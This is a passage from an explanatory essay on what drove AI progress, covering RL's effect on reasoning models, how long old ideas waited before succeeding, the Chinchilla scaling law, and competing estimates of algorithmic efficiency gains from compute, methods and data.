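Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided that difficulty by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems. In pretraining, the models saw only problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning never raised the share of these problems that the models could solve within 128 attempts. But when the researchers used slightly harder problems for reinforcement learning, with 11 to 14 operations, the models learned to solve problems they previously couldn't, including some with up to 20 operations.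 Training on problems that were far too hard did not help in the same way. Pretraining still mattered a great deal. The later training carried over to a type of story that made up 1% of the pretraining text, but not to one that made up 0.1% or less. These models had only 100 million weights, but the result explains why the other studies disagree, since standard mathematics tests use material that pretraining already covers well.

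*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving basic steps can itself create new abilities. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves a problem with 50 independent steps about once in 70,000 attempts. At 98% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. Whether that is a new ability or a more reliable old one, the model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise holds that ordinary training gets no signal from the hardest problems, and that raising the difficulty gradually can take a model beyond the abilities it started with.

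Reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers by changing only a few of its token choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a base model with 4 billion weights to its trained version. Training had raised the model's score on AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the base model start with the word "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%. The base model evidently had most of the required skill but failed to use it at a few decisive points. With 256 attempts per problem, the combined model solved more problems than the trained model, 67.5% against 61.4%.

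On balance, reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model gained in pretraining, but it can extend them when the training problems are just beyond what the model can already do. As the model improves, harder problems come within range, so the process can repeat. None of the models in these experiments was among the largest, so the results don't show how far repetition can go.

### Sutton and Barto on language models

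Sutton and Barto shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on reinforcement learning. When they received it in March 2025, Barto criticised AI companies for releasing software to millions of people without proper safeguards. His criticism was more about engineering practice than about language models themselves.

Sutton has doubts about language models, even though his essay The Bitter Lesson is popular with people who build them because it favours general methods that benefit from more compute. He told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that the models mimic what people say and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. Patel suggested that pretraining could at least provide a prior, a first guess that later experience corrects. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a prior has to be a guess about some truth, and that predicting text involves no goal that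 would make one thing right to say and another wrong.

Reasoning models are evidence for Patel's view on this point, at least in mathematics. Pretraining gave them a starting point, whatever one calls it, from which rewards could improve them. Sutton's broader objection, that a model doesn't keep learning from its experience as an animal does, is harder to dismiss, because a model's weights normally stay fixed once people are using it. Littman, who has a similar concern, told Scallan that training on consequences works well in mathematics because a computer can check a proof, but that robots in people's homes are "very far behind". They learn from real events, which are slow to collect and include too many special cases.

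## How long the ideas waited, and who died before they worked

The convolutional network was more than twenty years old when AlexNet won, and REINFORCE was more than thirty when the first reasoning models appeared. In 2016 Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, argued that such delays are normal in AI and suggested a reason for them. His essay *Datasets Over Algorithms*, published by Edge, compares the age of the main algorithm with the age of the data in six highly publicised successes.

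| Success | Main algorithm | Its age in years | Data | Their age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's translation from Arabic and Chinese, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
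| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents, from Wikipedia and elsewhere | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet recognises objects, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | A collection of over fifty games | 2 |

(A hidden Markov model treats speech as the output of a chain of unseen states. NegaScout is a way to search chess moves while skipping those that cannot affect the choice, and a mixture of experts combines several specialised models.)

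The algorithms were about 18 years old on average, and the datasets under 3. Wissner-Gross inferred that a shortage of data may have held the field back more than a shortage of algorithms. He suggested that important algorithms are often "latent" in the literature until someone applies a large, high-quality dataset and tunes them for the hardware of the day. His view is close to Andreessen's backlog, but he also proposes a reason for the delay and advises spending more on datasets.

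He also thought that, given the right training data, the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might already be enough for machines to write long creative works, complete standardised exams or even pass the Turing test within a few years. Language models have since done all three, but they used the transformer, which Google published a year after the essay, and far more compute than anyone spent on training in 2016. Better data alone might have been enough, but nobody has shown that.

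### Problems with the comparison

Wissner-Gross generally dated an algorithm from an early ancestor, but he dated Watson's documents from their latest update. Wikipedia opened in 2001, so if he had dated the documents from their origin too, much of Watson's data would have been ten years old instead of one. GoogLeNet used a new type of building block that its designers introduced in 2014. If the algorithm is dated from that block, its age is zero and the data are older.

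Another problem with the Atari and ImageNet results is that the dataset was also the test. No program could have matched people on ImageNet before ImageNet existed, which partly explains the short delay after its release. The Atari collection also wasn't a dataset in the usual sense, since DeepMind's program produced its own training data by playing the games.

He also left out the age of the chips. AlexNet's graphics processors had been on sale for about two years, so by the same reasoning they are as plausible a bottleneck as the pictures. For Deep Blue, chips are the more plausible bottleneck. It had hundreds of purpose-built chips and could examine some 200 million positions a second, which probably mattered more than its library of old games.

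Wissner-Gross describes five of the six algorithms as "a variant of" something older, but developing the variant can take most of the work. In *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary, Mark Liberman credits progress in speech recognition and translation to a very large number of small algorithmic improvements over several decades, without any major breakthrough. If he is right, an engineer who combined the algorithm published in 1984 with the data from 1991 would still have had a great deal to invent.

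ImageNet changed what researchers could do, so data mattered. But the six cases can't establish that data were the usual bottleneck.

### Waiting times for the ideas in present models

The same choices affect any such table, including the one below for the ideas behind present models. "Wide success" means the first system that led most of the field, or a very large number of users, to adopt the idea, and identifying that system is a matter of judgement.

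| Idea | First statement | First working demonstration | Wide success | Wait in years | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron | 1943 | 1951, a machine built by Minsky | 2012, AlexNet | 69 | Pitts and McCulloch, 1969 |
| Next-symbol prediction | 1948 | 1970s, IBM's speech recogniser | 2020, GPT-3 | 72 | Shannon, 2001; Jelinek, 2010 |
| Perceptron | 1957 | 1958 | 2012, AlexNet | 55 | Rosenblatt, 1971 |
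| Learning from later predictions | 1959 | 1959, Samuel's checkers program | 2015, Atari player | 56 | Samuel, 1990 |
| Many learning layers | 1965 | 1965 | 2012, AlexNet | 47 | Ivakhnenko, 2007 |
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 1986, as a way to train networks | 2012, AlexNet | 42 | Rumelhart (who rediscovered it), 2011 |
| Convolutional network | 1980 | 1989, LeCun's digit reader | 2012, AlexNet | 32 | |
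| REINFORCE | 1992 | 1992 | 2025, DeepSeek-R1 | 33 | Williams, 2024 |
| LSTM | 1997 | 1997 | 2015, Android speech recognition | 18 | |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2017 | 2020, GPT-3 | 3 | |

Most of these waits depend heavily on the chosen start and end dates. George Nagy (2011), in *Frank Rosenblatt, my distinguished advisor*, credits backpropagation to Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho in 1969. The wait from backpropagation to AlexNet is 52 years if it starts with Kelley's flight-path paper of 1960, 43 with Bryson and Ho, 38 with Werbos's thesis and 26 with the paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams. The end date matters just as much. Banks were reading cheques with convolutional networks by the mid-1990s, and if that counts as wide success, the wait for those networks falls from 32 years to about 15.

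The rows aren't independent either. Half of them end with AlexNet, so they describe five ideas behind one success, which is much weaker evidence than five separate successes would be.

### The people who did not see it

Andreessen's remark that many of the scientists "never actually saw it work" is true of several people in the table, but they had hoped for different things.

Alan Turing died in June 1954, aged 41. Four years earlier he had predicted that in about fifty years a computer could pass for a person in five minutes of typed conversation at least 30% of the time. He had also proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. That approach is closer to how AI is built today than most AI research of the 1960s was.

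Pitts and McCulloch, who had wanted to explain the brain, both died in 1969. "We know how we know," McCulloch told a group of philosophy students after the 1943 paper. Pitts went on to write a dissertation on how a randomly connected network might become orderly as its neurons' thresholds changed. This was a step towards the learning that the 1943 paper lacked, but he burned the dissertation and his notes. Frog experiments that he helped to publish in 1959 disappointed him further, because they indicated that the eye does much of the interpretation before any signal reaches the brain. The University of Houston's radio essay *The McCulloch-Pitts Model* calls the pair's account of how the brain works "spectacularly wrong", but credits them with starting the research that led to today's AI.

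Rosenblatt drowned in a boating accident on his 43rd birthday, in July 1971. In 1958 he had claimed that people could build artificial brains that would make copies of themselves and know that they existed, according to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*. He was mainly interested in real brains. His doctoral student Nagy quotes his description of the perceptron as "first and foremost a brain model" and sees no indication that Rosenblatt ever considered gradient descent.

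Samuel had a more modest aim. In the late 1940s he conceived of a checkers program that would beat the world champion, according to *Professor Arthur Samuel* (1990), a Stanford University memorial by three colleagues. It never did, and other programs overtook it in the 1970s. He died in July 1990, four years before the program Chinook took the world title, mainly through search and stored endgames rather than learning. His colleagues wrote that he was realistic about how far the field was from human-level intelligence. In *The Banishment of Paper-Work*, a 1964 forecast of the world of 1984, he noted that Babbage's computer had taken a hundred years to arrive.

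Shannon's expectations varied. Futility Closet's *Things to Come* (2024) repeats four goals for AI that he set in 1984, half in jest, with a deadline of 2001. One program should become world chess champion, another have a poem accepted by the New Yorker, a third prove the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about prime numbers), and a fourth pick stocks that outperformed the prime rate by 50%. In *Profile of Claude Shannon* (1987), he told Anthony Liversidge that machines might do almost everything better than people "within a century or so". John Horgan's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory* reports that two years later Shannon thought it plausible that machines would be beyond humans in "a few decades". When he died in February 2001, only the chess goal had clearly been met.

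Jelinek, who died in September 2010, is the main exception to Andreessen's remark. By then statistical methods had taken over speech recognition and translation, and Liberman writes that Jelinek "lived to see the triumph of his ideas". His career also shows that more than a lack of data delayed Shannon's approach to language. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that a statistical model could not distinguish "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the same words in reverse, since neither had ever occurred in English. Fernando Pereira showed in 2000 that such a model can, but by then the argument had helped to put a generation of linguists off counting words. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories and a friend of Shannon's, also set the work back. He chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation, and in 1969 he compared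 the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. Most American groups then kept to small problems or left the field. Jelinek himself had considered moving into linguistics in the early 1960s, and went to Cornell partly because a linguist there wanted to work with him. But the linguist had taken up composing operas instead, so Jelinek spent the next ten years on information theory.

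Ivakhnenko died in 2007 at 94, when few people outside his speciality thought his layered models had led to anything important. He had designed them to predict the behaviour of complicated systems from limited data, not to imitate a mind.

Rumelhart died in March 2011, about a year and a half before AlexNet, and illness had ended his research more than a decade earlier. He had seen backpropagation become famous and useful, but he studied human thought. According to Stanford Report's *The cognitive research behind AI's rise* (2024), the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research had funded him, Hinton and James McClelland to model human cognition. "I was never thinking about building an AI," McClelland said.

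McCulloch, Pitts and Rosenblatt were mainly trying to develop a theory of the brain, but their mathematics turned out to be useful for AI. Andreessen was therefore too generous to them when he called the early scientists "fundamentally correct about what they were doing".

Andreessen's own two examples, Newell (died 1992) and McCarthy (died 2011), fit less well because they worked mainly on symbolic AI, as did Newell's collaborator Herbert Simon (died 2001). Developers still use some of their work. McCarthy, for instance, proposed in the early 1960s that computers should check mathematical proofs, and such checkers can now supply rewards for training. Minsky is harder to place. He built a neural network machine in 1951, wrote his doctoral thesis on neural networks, and then spent most of his career on other approaches. He died in January 2016, after AlexNet but two months before AlphaGo beat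 Lee Sedol.

Some of these people missed the success because they died young rather than because the wait was unusually long. Rosenblatt was eleven months younger than Minsky and would have been 84 when AlexNet won. By contrast, Williams died in February 2024, less than a year before DeepSeek described training R1 with a descendant of his rule.

### What successes leave out

Both tables include only ideas that succeeded, because an idea that never worked has no waiting time. Expert systems, which absorbed much of the field's money in the 1980s, have no row because they didn't lead to today's AI. These omissions matter for the claim that useful ideas remain, because waiting times don't show what share of ideas succeeded. Suppose 10 ideas from some period succeeded after an average of 18 years. If researchers published 1,000 ideas in that period, searching the old literature would be almost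 hopeless, but if they published only 20, it would be very rewarding.

Looking back from a fixed date also makes waits seem to shrink. In the second table they fall from around 70 years for the ideas of the 1940s to 3 for the transformer. This may not mean that the field now adopts ideas much faster, because an idea from 2017 that needs forty years isn't in the table yet. Suppose ideas always take 10, 30 or 50 years, with equal probability. By 2026 all the ideas of 1970 have succeeded, after 30 years on average. Of the ideas of 2010, only those that took 10 years have succeeded, so the average wait seems to have fallen from 30 years to 10 even though ideas take as long as they did before.

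The transformer shows that a long wait isn't necessary. Google published it in June 2017, and OpenAI published GPT-3 just under three years later, in May 2020. But someone using Wissner-Gross's method could also describe GPT-3 as a variant of Bengio's neural language model, which was then 17 years old, or of Shannon's word-by-word prediction, which was then 72 years old. All of these descriptions are defensible, but they give very different impressions of how long good ideas take to work.

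A sample drawn from textbooks is fairer than one drawn from famous successes, because it can include algorithms that never made the news. It is still biased, because textbooks omit ideas that nobody found useful. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), a study of computer science in general, used 57 textbooks to identify 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for the same problem. It found an average of 1.44 improvements per family after the first algorithm, counting families that never improved.

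The waiting times suggest that age and neglect are weak evidence against an unused idea. Researchers ignored backpropagation because they expected it to fail, and they ignored word statistics partly because of an argument that turned out to be wrong. Both ideas later worked, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss them in 1975 because nobody was using them.

To estimate how many such ideas remain, one would have to choose the sample before looking at the results. A historian could take every method presented at a large AI conference in 1990, follow each one to the present, and calculate for each decade

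rate of success = ideas that came into wide use / ideas still unused when the decade began

If 1,000 ideas were unused in 2010 and 5 of them came into use by 2020, the rate would be 0.5% per decade. Histories of AI usually cover only the 5. Even a study that counted all 1,000 would have to decide how much a method may change before it counts as a new idea, and a rule that allowed more change could make the rate several times higher.

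## How much of the progress came from ideas and how much from compute

Most of the progress in AI may have come from faster computers, even though the old literature contained many good ideas. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton argued that the main lesson of AI's history is that general methods able to exploit more computation eventually beat the rest by a wide margin. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, although most researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed. If it were, building human knowledge into a program would be one of the only ways to improve it. But over slightly more time than a typical research project takes, much more computation becomes available, which favours methods that can use it.

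Chess is one of Sutton's examples. Deep Blue won by massive search, which dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to exploit people's understanding of the game.

The essay is about which kinds of methods work best in the long run. Ideas still have value in this view, since searching ahead is itself an idea. The essay doesn't estimate how much of the progress came from ideas and how much from compute, which would require knowing how much a model improves when only compute grows.

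### Scaling laws and the Chinchilla correction

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a language model's error from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published an influential one in 2022. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, give it as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the average error per token, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because text is partly unpredictable. (Shannon was after much the same quantity with his guessing game.) The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third the penalty for too little text. With the constants that Hoffmann's group fitted,

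L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can enlarge the model only by training it on less text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann's group concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. Developers call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model the group trained to demonstrate it.

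Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write out both rules in full. For GPT-3's budget of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the formulas give very different models:

| Split of the budget | Weights | Tokens | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan rule | 510 billion | 100 billion | 2.07 |
| GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2.00 |
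| Chinchilla formula | 25 billion | 2.1 trillion | 1.95 |

(Hoffmann's group also recommended a rule of thumb, 20 tokens per weight. It gives about 50 billion weights and a trillion tokens, with almost the same predicted error as the last row.)

These small differences in error correspond to large differences in compute, because error falls slowly as compute grows. Even with the best split between model size and training data, ten times the compute removes only about 30% of the error above 1.69. A developer using the Chinchilla formula could therefore have matched GPT-3's predicted error with about a third of its compute, and the Kaplan model's with about an eleventh. Later researchers traced Kaplan's mistake to experiments on small models, a weight count that left out the word vectors, and a fixed-length warm-up at the start of training.

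### The 22,000-fold estimate

Savings like these are called compute-equivalent gains. For two training methods that reach the same performance,

gain = compute the old method needs / compute the new method needs

so a method that halves the compute has a gain of 2.

Ho and colleagues estimated the combined gain from all improvements in pretraining. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. They fitted a scaling law in which each weight and each token becomes more effective by a fixed percentage every year, whatever the model's size. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The doubling time in Moore's law is about three times as long.

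Continued from 2014 to 2023, the halving adds up to a gain of about 22,000. (Gundlach and colleagues date the same figure from 2012, when the data begin.) Compute itself grew about a million-fold over those years. Since the two factors multiply, logarithms are the natural way to compare them:

log 1,000,000 / log (1,000,000 × 22,000) ≈ 6 / 10.3 ≈ 58%

By this estimate, compute accounts for a bit more than half of the progress and better methods for the rest. A second calculation in the same study averaged each factor's contribution over the different orders in which the factors could be added. It put the share from larger models and datasets at 60 to 95%.

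Ho and colleagues call the 22,000-fold saving a naive extrapolation. Nobody has observed a saving that large, and every gain in the study's data is smaller than 10,000-fold. The researchers also warn that newer methods and bigger models arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain by experiment. They trained a small transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one newer part at a time with its older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error.

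| Modern part | Older part | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block of the network | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | The 2017 transformer's encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Cosine schedule for the step size | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

Most of these gains are small, and they overlap. Multiplying the separate results for four parts predicted a 3.55-fold gain, but when the researchers put back the older versions of all four at once, they measured a 1.33-fold gain. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T. Swapping one part at a time would therefore exaggerate how much each part had contributed.

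Moving from an LSTM to the modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the gains from the individual changes. The researchers then added published estimates for three improvements they had not tested: better training data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of the weights for each token. That brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

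### Gains that grow with compute

They found most of it by training models of different sizes. For each design they fitted a curve of the form

error − 1.9 = A · C^(−a)

where C is compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the unavoidable error on their data. The exponent a came out at 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. Ten times the compute thus removes about 14% of an LSTM's avoidable error and about 19% of a transformer's.

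That small difference compounds as compute grows. If a transformer's compute grows tenfold, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times as much, to match it, so the LSTM's disadvantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase. Within the experiments, the transformer's gain was 7.9-fold at a high error and 29-fold at a lower one. At the compute of a typical notable model in 2017, the fitted curves put the gain at about 77-fold.

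An innovation is scale-dependent if its gain changes with the amount of compute. The Chinchilla rule is also scale-dependent, because the two ways of splitting the budget are about equally good near 10²⁰ FLOP and the gap between them grows above that. A transformer with the older parts had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's, so the smaller changes in the table save roughly the same percentage of compute at any size.

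Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. The gain over an LSTM then has three factors:

- from an LSTM to a transformer with the Kaplan split: 352
- from the Kaplan split to the Chinchilla split: 3.7
- all the scale-independent changes, including mixture of experts: 2.6

The three factors multiply to about 3,390, or 3,360 if they aren't rounded first. Their base-10 logarithms are 2.55, 0.57 and 0.41, which add up to 3.53. The first two contribute 3.12 of that total, or 88%. The figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times larger than 3,360, and the difference could come from better data, smaller innovations that nobody tested, or errors in either figure.

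### Two steps, in 2017 and 2022

If this is right, most of the measured gain came from two steps, and both helped as much as they did because compute grew. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the changes together reduce the compute needed by perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law delivers in ten years. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, makes a similar comparison with figures from an earlier version of the MIT study. That version extended the curves to the larger models of 2025 and estimated a 21,400-fold gain. The gain would have been only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

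Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), gives an example of how growth in compute can be mistaken for new ideas. Suppose transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. If developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then only enlarged their models, Ho's method would still have recorded a further tenfold algorithmic gain by 2025. Gundlach and colleagues likewise point out that the measured gain depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves in efficiency by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

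The experiments point to two large gains, from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, which fits poorly with Andreessen's account. If researchers had been drawing steadily on a large stock of old ideas, we would expect moderate gains from many sources. Both ideas were also recent. The transformer was new in 2017, although attention was slightly older, and the Chinchilla rule corrected a mistake made only two years earlier.

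But both sides of the comparison use the old ideas. The baseline LSTM is a 1997 design trained by backpropagation, so whatever those two ideas contributed cancels out. A compute-equivalent gain for backpropagation may not exist. If an older method stops improving at some point, no amount of compute lets it catch up, and the ratio is undefined. For example, a table of three-word sequences would never do what GPT-3 does, however big the computer. These studies measure what new methods added after about 2012, so they can't be used to divide the credit between compute and the earlier ideas that made compute useful.

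These figures give a rough idea of how much time the two steps saved. Without them, matching a typical notable model of 2023 would have taken about 1,300 times as much compute (352 × 3.7). The compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so that is roughly five years of growth, assuming someone was willing to pay for it. The real delay would probably have been longer, because the figures measure operations rather than hours, and an LSTM takes longer to do the same number of operations because it has to read text in order.

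Scale dependence also makes the remaining backlog harder to judge. A method that did slightly worse than its rivals on 1995 computers might do much better than them today, and a test on a small model might not show this. Forethought is more optimistic about finding such methods, arguing that a large enough advantage is hard to miss. If the transformer had not been invented yet, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly at 2026 scale that someone would notice.

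### How far to trust the extrapolation

The MIT researchers ran their final experiments in three days on eight GPUs. Their models had at most 29 million weights, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay in the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, describes the earlier version of the study as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The latest version extends the LSTM curve about as far.

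Small errors in the exponents matter a lot over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, keeping the curves fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent steps still accounted for most of the gain in both cases, so the 88% figure is more reliable than the 3,360, though still imprecise. A more basic worry is that a well-tuned LSTM might have done better, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers and hardly any time doing the same for LSTMs.

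Evidence also suggests that scale matters more than the study assumes. The study treats mixture of experts as a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought cites two papers with higher estimates, 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. In both, the gain keeps growing with compute.

Parker Whitfill pointed out that Ho's method treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date. If the better-funded ones also had better methods, the 22,000 estimate could be far too high. The Epoch AI essay, whose author worked on the 2024 study, calls this objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

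Byrnes reached a similar conclusion, partly by relying on Gundlach's results. He credits the transformer with a very large gain, and all other changes to the core training method since 2018 with a gain of less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He counts other kinds of progress separately. One is making better use of particular chips, which takes constant work but is limited because a chip can't be more than 100% busy. Others, such as training models to follow instructions or to reason, change what a model can do and are hard to express as savings in compute.

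As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open model from Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a roughly 600-fold drop. He guesses that cheaper hardware contributed 6-fold, better training methods 5-fold, better use of the chips 2.5-fold and better data 8-fold. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit, and he says he has no experience training language models. The breakdown shows that several modest gains can multiply into a very large one, but not how much each actually contributed.

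### Better data

Data, which is neither compute nor an algorithm, is the largest factor in that guess. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress came from data. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025 that is far better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, although the two have nearly the same design. Llama 2 trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 trained on large amounts of artificial mathematics, code and question-and-answer text similar to what developers test. Millidge compares this to coaching a child from birth for one exam. He also cites the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that prepare training data, which was around $1 billion each.

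He offered little direct evidence, but he proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment very close to this. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models using combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The oldest dataset held web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest came from a much larger web crawl, and its makers had trained a classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

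Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a 12.0-fold gain, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both gave about a 15-fold gain over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold, so here too the separate gains overlap.

Part of the gain from data depends on the test. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older Reddit-based set, probably because little of it helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. It might have done better than the Reddit-based set on a programming test. The models were also small, and Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large ones, which have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text along with good text. They think the newer recipes mainly helped by keeping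 very large training runs from breaking down, which an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure.

The use of expert-written training data seems to conflict with Sutton's lesson. Millidge observes that companies now pay doctors, scientists and other specialists to write out questions, answers and reasoning. He likens this to the expert systems of the 1980s, whose builders also tried to put specialists' knowledge into machines. If models still need such data, they still depend on human knowledge in the way Sutton warned against. However, Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter the data at all. Nobody has published a comparison at the scale of the largest models that would settle this.

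The dispute over filtering hardly affects the claim about eighty years of research, because the text came from the web and most of the techniques for selecting it are recent. A large contribution from data would leave a smaller share of the progress for both old ideas and compute.

### Advancing the frontier and catching up

Some estimates of progress are much higher than any of these, mainly because they measure how quickly others can match the best models with fewer resources, rather than what made those models so good.

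Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied both with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's compute, release period and developer to predict its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The compute behind the top-scoring model rose about 5,000-fold over the period, while methods that all developers shared brought a gain of only 7.5. Compute explained 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models. (Neil Thompson also co-wrote the studies by Ho's and Gundlach's groups, so the three are not fully independent.)

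Yet the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score on the same test fell 50-fold among the major developers, and almost 8,000-fold with smaller developers included. These results can both be true because the leading companies used their efficiency gains and a great deal of extra money to build better models, while others used the new methods to build cheaper ones. The study also found large differences in skill, with some developers of small models getting up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others.

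The highest estimates are of catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's score falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, estimates this for a series of scores on an index of ten tests. For each score, Scher found the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less compute, then drew a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average weighted by his confidence in each line. The individual lines varied from about 2-fold to nearly 30,000-fold a year, and some rest on only two models released weeks apart. Scher expected about 20-fold for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200.

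Catching up is easier partly because developers can use an earlier model to train a later one. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one's output. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of its training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's own training gives a more than 30-fold gain in efficiency, but that training depended on BERT. Later developers also know which tests people will use to judge their models. Reasoning models also shift some computation from training to use, so a count of training compute leaves it out.

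Converted to yearly rates, the main estimates look like this:

| Estimate | Performance held equal | Source of the savings | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Score on easy tests | Public recipes and data, small models | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Prediction error | Known methods, as compute grows | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Prediction error | All pretraining methods and data | about 3-fold |
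| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro score | Methods that all developers share | roughly 3-fold |
| Epoch AI | General ability | All training methods and data | about 10-fold |
| MIRI | Score on an index of tests | Anything that helps a cheaper model catch up | 16- to 60-fold |

Epoch AI's figure is a best guess with a range of 2 to 50, and unlike the first three rows, it includes training after pretraining. The essay's author finds the figure hard to reconcile with the history. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain implies that DeepSeek-V3 was a million times as efficient, although the two designs are not very different. The author suspects that better data and scale dependence together explain this, but isn't sure that the numbers add up.

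Using the wrong row can badly distort a forecast. The catch-up rate is useful for predicting when a small company will be able to match today's best model. But multiplying it by the growth in compute to predict the next best model would count distillation as progress at the frontier, where there is no better model to learn from. If most of the gain depends on scale, a forecaster also can't assume that the lower rates, of 2- or 3-fold a year, will continue after compute stops growing, or that automated researchers could sustain them with a fixed supply of chips.

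## Earlier forecasts and earlier booms

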